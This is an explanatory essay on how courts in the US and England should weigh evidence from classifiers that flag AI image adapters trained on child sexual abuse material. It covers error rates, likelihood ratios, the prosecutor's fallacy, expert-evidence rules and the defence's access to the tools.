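The figure of 24 compares CSAM adapters with ordinary ones, such as those for landscapes. If a man says he trained his adapter on lawful adult pornography, the relevant false positive rate is the one for pornography adapters. That rate was 1.90 percent on FLUX, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 53. It was about 2 to 4 percent on the other two base models, which gives a ratio of 25 to 50. Nobody has measured the rate for adapters trained on clinical photographs of children, so an expert cannot give a likelihood ratio in the illustrator's case.

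Some software reports a "likelihood ratio" that differs from the usual forensic one. Zhang and colleagues explain that newer membership tests compare how probable a model's error on a picture would be with and without that picture in the training data. Testers often estimate this from models they train themselves, so the ratio is less reliable the less those models resemble the suspect one. Zhang and colleagues also put the probability under the innocent explanation in the numerator, so a small ratio is incriminating. An expert who quotes such a ratio should say which explanation is in the numerator.

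### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

The false positive rate of 4.21 percent is the chance that the test will flag a given lawful adapter. On the hosting site, an adapter that the test flags has a 97.7 percent chance of being lawful. A prosecutor may confuse the two figures and tell the jury that a flagged adapter has only a 4.21 percent chance of being lawful, an error known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

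The English Court of Appeal addressed the prosecutor's fallacy in a DNA case, *R v Doheny and Adams* (1996). It held that a scientist should tell the jury how rare a matching DNA profile is, but should not give an opinion on how likely it is that the accused left the sample. An expert on adapters could likewise say that the result is about 24 times more probable if the adapter learned from CSAM than if it learned from ordinary pictures. The expert should not say that the adapter is 96 percent certain to be unlawful, because that figure includes a judgment about the other evidence, which is for the jury to make.

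The defence can make the opposite mistake by arguing that a flag is worthless because the test would also flag 4,206 lawful adapters. The flag still multiplies the odds that the accusation is true by about 24, and the other evidence may rule out nearly all of those lawful adapters.

An English court might not let the expert mention the number 24. In *R v T* (2010), a footwear examiner had used likelihood ratios based partly on rough figures for how common the trainers were. The Court of Appeal quashed the murder conviction and held that such calculations need a firm statistical basis, as they have for DNA. Many statisticians criticised the judgment, since leaving out the numbers doesn't make an opinion better founded. But the data on adapters are closer to the data on trainers than to a DNA database, so an expert should be ready to explain the finding in words as well.

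### What a flag can justify

A hosting site that screens uploads can tolerate many false flags if a flag only sends the file to a reviewer. At ten minutes per file, checking 4,306 files would take about 720 hours and delay some lawful uploads. Reviewers can read the descriptions and look at the uploader's other files without running the adapter. A missed adapter may do more lasting harm than a false flag, because users can copy it before anyone notices, so a site has good reason to set a low threshold. But if the site automatically reported every flagged uploader to the police, it would wrongly report the uploaders of 4,206 adapters. Suriyakumar and colleagues, who propose their method for screening, warn that automated filtering without clear policies and human oversight could drift into censorship.

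**Grounds for a search.** American police generally need probable cause to search someone's home. The Supreme Court described this standard in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) as a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. In England and Wales, the general power to issue search warrants under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 requires reasonable grounds for believing that someone has committed an indictable offence. The courts have not turned either standard into a percentage, but a flag with a one in 43 chance of being right should not be enough by itself to meet either one.

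Other evidence can change this quickly. If the uploader had advertised the file on an abuse forum, and the advertisement alone gave a one in ten chance that the file was unlawful, the flag would raise that to 73 percent. A police officer who applies for a warrant should explain the false positive rate and why the police tested this file, because a magistrate who reads only that "software identified the file as CSAM" can't tell whether the case is strong or very weak.

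The prosecution must prove its whole case beyond reasonable doubt, although no single piece of evidence has to meet that standard. If a flag is 96 percent likely to be right, there is still a one in 25 chance that the adapter was lawful. The flag also concerns only what the adapter was trained on, so the prosecution would still have to prove purpose. A flag can support a case that rests mainly on a training folder, captions and messages, but a conviction that depended on the flag would be unsafe.

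### What 18, 34 and 74 successes allow

Gaussian probing missed none of the 18, 34 and 74 CSAM adapters for the three base models. To see how far this supports a claim about other adapters, let p be the true detection rate. The chance of detecting n adapters out of n is then pⁿ. A one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Base model | Detected | Lower bound on the detection rate | A negative result favours innocence by at least |
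|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 of 18 | 85% | about 6 times |
| SDXL | 34 of 34 | 92% | about 12 times |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 of 74 | 96% | about 24 times |

The last column is the likelihood ratio for a negative result at the lower bound. With only 18 examples, an expert can say only that a negative result is about six times more probable for a lawful adapter than for a CSAM adapter. A negative result would prove that an adapter was not a CSAM adapter only if the method detected every one.

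These bounds assume that the adapters are independent and representative of the ones police will encounter. If the 18 adapters came from only three makers, each with a consistent way of working, the sample might provide little more evidence than three independent cases. The lower bound for three successes out of three is 37 percent.

The small number of CSAM adapters hardly affects the value of a positive result. Even at the lower bound for FLUX, the likelihood ratio falls only from 24 to 23. The number of lawful adapters tested matters far more. If a laboratory tests 500 and wrongly flags 21, the measured rate is 4.2 percent, but the true rate could reasonably be between about 2.7 and 6.3 percent, which gives likelihood ratios between 37 and 16. To support a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the laboratory would have to test about 3,000 comparable lawful adapters without one false flag.

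### When two findings count as one

An examiner who doubts a flag may run a second test. Suppose the hosting site puts its 4,306 flagged adapters through another classifier, which also detects every unlawful adapter and has a false positive rate of 4.21 percent. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the second flags 177 of the 4,206 lawful adapters that the first wrongly flagged. That leaves 277 flagged adapters, of which 100, or 36 percent, are unlawful.

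But both classifiers may have learned from the same reference collection, so that the pictures that mislead one tend to mislead the other. If the second repeats 60 percent of the first one's mistakes, 2,524 lawful adapters remain and only 3.8 percent of the flags are right. The general rule is

LR for both = LR of the first × P(second flag | first flag, unlawful) / P(second flag | first flag, lawful)

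An expert may multiply two separately measured likelihood ratios only if the first result doesn't change the chance of the second, whichever side's account is true. Nobody has published the conditional rates needed to combine the results of tests on adapters. If Gaussian probing and the singular-vector method agree, an expert should therefore report the agreement without multiplying their likelihood ratios.

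Two tests are not independent if one innocent explanation would produce both results, even if the tests use different mathematics. For example, the illustrator's clinical photographs could cause both Gaussian probing and the singular-vector method to flag her adapter, and could also cause a membership test to respond to abuse images with similar poses. Repeating Gaussian probing with fresh noise adds even less, because it reduces random variation but does not correct any fault in the reference collection.

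Findings that share a source are not independent evidence. A filename, a description and a trigger word may all come from one uploader who was lying to attract buyers. A file descended from an abuse model may have inherited its specialisation from that model, so its descent and its specialisation are not separate evidence against the last person to train it.

Findings support each other more strongly if they could be wrong only for unrelated reasons. Suppose a classifier flags an adapter, and bank records show a payment on the day a seller sent the accused a file with the same hash, which the seller had advertised for producing abuse images. The classifier could be wrong because its reference collection is poor, but that wouldn't create a bank record, and any exaggeration in the seller's advertisement wouldn't affect the classifier's result.

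Investigators can also count one finding twice without noticing. Suppose police search a man's home because a screening test flagged his upload. A prosecutor might argue that an adapter found on a suspect's computer is as likely as not to be unlawful, and then present the flag as further evidence. That counts the flag twice, because it is the reason he is a suspect. The starting odds have to come from everything except the flag, and if the police had nothing else, those odds are 1 to 999.

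### A warning from older forensic methods

Courts have often accepted matching methods before anyone had properly measured how often they were wrong. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed several of them in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. It found that bite-mark analysis was far from scientifically valid. Fingerprint comparison was valid, but its false positive rate could be as high as one in 306 according to one study and one in 18 according to another. PCAST concluded that an examiner's experience and confidence could not replace studies of examiners' error rates.

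Firearm examiners look for marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe how study design affected the examiners' apparent accuracy. In earlier studies, the gun that fired the ammunition was always among the options, and the false positive rate was 0.02 percent. In a study without that guarantee, the rate was 1.5 percent, 75 times as high. Assuming examiners never miss a true match, the likelihood ratio falls from 5,000 to about 67. Many image-attribution studies have the same weakness, because the true source is always one of the candidates.

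Rezaei and Liu found a similar problem in membership tests on image classifiers. The tests had low false positive rates overall, but the rate was up to several thousand times higher on unseen pictures similar to the training pictures. They compare this with DNA analysis, where the analyst chooses a reference population that suits the case. They conclude that these tests can guide an investigation but should not stand alone as proof that a particular picture was in the training data.

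The Open University recounts an English case, *R v Dallagher*, in which the Court of Appeal quashed convictions that rested partly on ear prints and ordered a retrial. DNA evidence then cleared the accused, and the prosecution offered no evidence against him.

The US Justice Department rejected PCAST's recommendations, and most American judges kept admitting firearm comparisons, though some limited how much certainty an examiner could express. Tests on adapters should be easier to validate than these older methods. A firearm examiner can compare only a limited number of cartridge cases in a day, while a laboratory can run the same classifier on thousands of lawful adapters and get a score for each. Lack of time is therefore not a good reason for a laboratory to offer a classifier to a court without having done this.

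### Expert evidence in American courts

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal trials. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment states that the party must show this to be more likely than not. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

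In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges several factors for assessing a method, including whether it has been tested and peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. No single factor is decisive. Some states instead use the older *Frye* test, which depends on general acceptance and would be hard for a new weight classifier to pass.

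An expert who relies on an AI tool, such as a classifier trained on reference adapters, already has to satisfy Rule 702. But AI output can also reach the jury without an expert. For example, a police officer who doesn't know how a program works might testify that it flagged the file. The committee published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to address this gap. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* shows that the first version applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" but exempted basic scientific instruments.

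Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" in proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 was too broad. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require an expert in all but exceptional cases, but decided not to send the new version out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled an October symposium to consider whether the rule was needed at all, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

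The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes closing the gap another way, by treating an AI system's statements as hearsay (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them. Under Bellin's proposal, the same limit would apply to repeating the output of a chatbot or classifier, subject to exceptions.

The note to the draft Rule 707 is a useful checklist for cross-examination, though it isn't law. It covers whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether someone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. Under the note, a court should usually reject a process that nobody can explain, unless an expert can show how the machine was trained and validation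 studies establish a low error rate. A classifier for CSAM adapters would do reasonably well on explanation, because the underlying calculation is simple, but badly on independent evaluation.

American prosecutors have a further difficulty if only an authorised organisation may hold the CSAM adapters. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), an expert had told a jury what an absent analyst found in a drug test. The Supreme Court held that this violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses if the analyst's statements were testimonial, meaning roughly that the analyst made them for use in a prosecution. The committee reports that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may even rely on an absent analyst's report without disclosing it. The person who ran the test on a suspect adapter should therefore expect to testify.

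### Expert evidence in England and Wales

English law reached a similar position by another route. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed a statutory test of whether expert evidence is "sufficiently reliable to be admitted". The government declined to legislate, but the Court of Appeal was already applying much the same test. *'A new and more rigorous approach' to expert evidence* cites *R v Dlugosz*, a case about mixed DNA samples, as an example. Morgan writes in *Criminal Procedure Rules* that the reliability requirement has been part of the Criminal Practice Directions since 29 May 2023, and passes on advice that experts should include a section on methodology in their reports.

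The directions, which ABC Food Law reproduces in part, list factors for judges to consider. They include the quality of the data, the validity of the method, how safe the inference is, the margin of uncertainty in any test, whether other specialists have reviewed the material, and whether the expert followed established practice. These factors largely match those in *Daubert*, although they do not explicitly include an error rate. In *Dlugosz*, the court allowed experts to give an opinion without a statistical figure, provided that the opinion had some other sufficiently reliable basis and the jury understood its limits. A prosecutor might cite *Dlugosz* to offer a weight classifier's result without a measured error rate. The comparison with DNA evidence is weak, because a DNA analyst can draw on long experience of similar samples, and no examiner has comparable experience with CSAM adapters.

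The Forensic Science Regulator sets quality standards for forensic work in criminal cases. The second version of its statutory code, *Forensic science activities* (2025), came into force on 2 October 2025. It requires laboratories to use valid methods and competent staff, and it applies to individual practitioners and police officers as well as companies. It covers capturing and analysing data from digital storage devices, but its list of activities has no entry for examining AI models. Copying an adapter from a seized drive is plainly digital forensics. It is less clear whether classifying the adapter's weights is part of the same activity or a new one that the code does not yet cover.

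Experts who carry out a covered activity must declare in their reports whether they complied with the code. The Forensic Capability Network's *Declaration Guidance Version 3* (2026) says these declarations are meant to help courts identify risks and assess admissibility, and that a declaration must reflect the combined status of all the activities in a report. If the code does cover weight classification, a laboratory could not declare its whole report compliant just because it had copied the drive correctly. Breaching the code doesn't automatically exclude the evidence, but a court can take the breach into account.

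### How each family of methods measures up

The table applies four of the *Daubert* factors to the methods for examining models. The English factors would lead to much the same assessment.

| Method | Testing | Known error rate | Standards | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training records and hashes | Long use in ordinary cases | Negligible for a hash match, unmeasured for reading captions or logs | Established for digital storage | General |
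| Lineage | Mostly language models, with one large study of Stable Diffusion 2 | 2% false positives in that study | None specific | Among researchers |
| Fingerprints | Mostly language models and small classifiers | Calculable only under assumptions, and vulnerable to false ownership claims | None specific | Disputed |
| Image attribution | Often with the true source among the options | 63–92% of pictures from four unlisted fine-tunes misattributed | None specific | Limited |
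| Training-data tests | Extensive, mostly on large models | Impossible to bound for large commercial models, except with canaries or extraction | None specific | Disputed |
| Output comparison | New controls needed in each case | Depends on those controls | None specific | Sound logic, often unlawful for CSAM |
| Weights and internal activity | One study with CSAM adapters | Under 1% to 4.21% for ordinary adapters, none for full fine-tunes | None specific | Too new |

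Only training records and hashes do well on all four factors, and an examiner can explain them without specialist research. Lineage evidence from weights could probably satisfy a court if the expert tested enough unrelated models of the same design. Weight classifiers need agreed procedures as well as more data. Suriyakumar and colleagues tried four ways of combining results from different layers, and the best one varied between base models. The differences were small, but a laboratory that chose the layers, method and threshold after seeing the suspect model's score could flag a model that a fixed procedure would not. The laboratory should record these choices before it opens the model file.

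### Access for the defence

A defence expert can't check a result without the suspect file. Section 46B lets an expert in England or Wales hold it, but in the United States it is unclear whether the rule that keeps abuse images at a government facility also covers an adapter. The statutory definition of a visual depiction includes stored data that someone can convert into an image. A prosecutor could argue that an adapter meets this definition because software can convert it into images. The defence could reply that the file contains no particular image and produces nothing without a base model. If the defence is right, the ordinary rules would let its expert copy the file, although a judge could still issue a protective order restricting how the file is used.

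The defence also needs the material behind the test, most importantly the classifier, its code and threshold, the scores of all the reference adapters, and information about which adapters share a maker or a training set. An expert can use this to look for clusters in the reference collection without seeing any abuse images.

In England and Wales, a defendant who thinks the prosecution has withheld relevant material can apply to the court under section 8 of the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, but must first serve a defence statement. Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Criminal Practice Directions 2023* (2023), magistrates' courts must scrutinise requests to adjourn a trial for expert evidence, and an adjournment may not be appropriate if the opinion sought is speculative. A defence lawyer should therefore ask about the classifier as soon as the prosecution mentions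 it.

Rezaei and Liu describe a procedure that would suit these cases. They imagine a trial in which an investigator uses a membership test to accuse a company, and the company responds with many similar pictures that it certainly did not use. The judge has the investigator's test run on these pictures and dismisses the case if the false positive rate is much higher than the investigator claimed.

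The illustrator could do something similar with adapters. Her expert might train 50 adapters on clinical photographs from other published textbooks, mix them with unrelated adapters, and send them all to the organisation that holds the classifier without saying which are which. If the classifier flagged 15 of the 50, the false positive rate for adapters like hers would be 30 percent, and the likelihood ratio would be little more than 3. Neither side would have to hand over any abuse images. A man accused over a pornography adapter could use the same procedure with lawful pictures of adults.

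### Withheld details and independent replication

The published CSAM results would be difficult for others to reproduce, because Suriyakumar and colleagues withheld the details of the CSAM adapters. They also planned to delete their adult picture collections and the adapters trained on them on publication, partly because some of the pictures might show people who had not consented. Both decisions protect people from harm, but an outside expert who wanted to repeat even the lawful part of the work would have to train new adapters.

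Three of the paper's eight authors work at Thorn, the child-protection charity, and according to the paper, organisations may begin to use the method in partnership with Thorn. These ties are no reason to doubt the results, but a court should want an evaluation from someone who had no part in developing or supplying the tool.

The researchers also ask anyone who finds a weakness to report it to them privately and wait until they have fixed it before publishing. This is normal practice in computer security, and it makes the test harder for offenders to evade. In a criminal trial, however, a defence expert who finds that the classifier wrongly flags medical adapters must be able to tell the court at once. A closed hearing or a protective order could let the judge see the details while keeping them from the public. Earlier convictions may also need review if they relied on the same version of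 the classifier.

American courts have dealt with similar secrecy over software that interprets mixed DNA samples. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that the defence be given the source code of one such program, TrueAllele, under a protective order, although the company that sold it had argued that the code was a trade secret. Preventing child abuse is a much stronger reason for secrecy. It justifies hiding where the CSAM adapters are, but it doesn't justify hiding how the classifier reached its score.

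A convincing replication would test the original classifier, with its threshold unchanged, on CSAM adapters from different makers, held by a different authorised organisation. For FLUX, it should also use far more noise samples than the first study's four. The lawful adapters should include some trained on adult pornography and some trained on ordinary pictures of children, and someone should have checked their training folders. Without that check, nobody could tell whether a flagged pornography adapter was a false positive or a correct detection.
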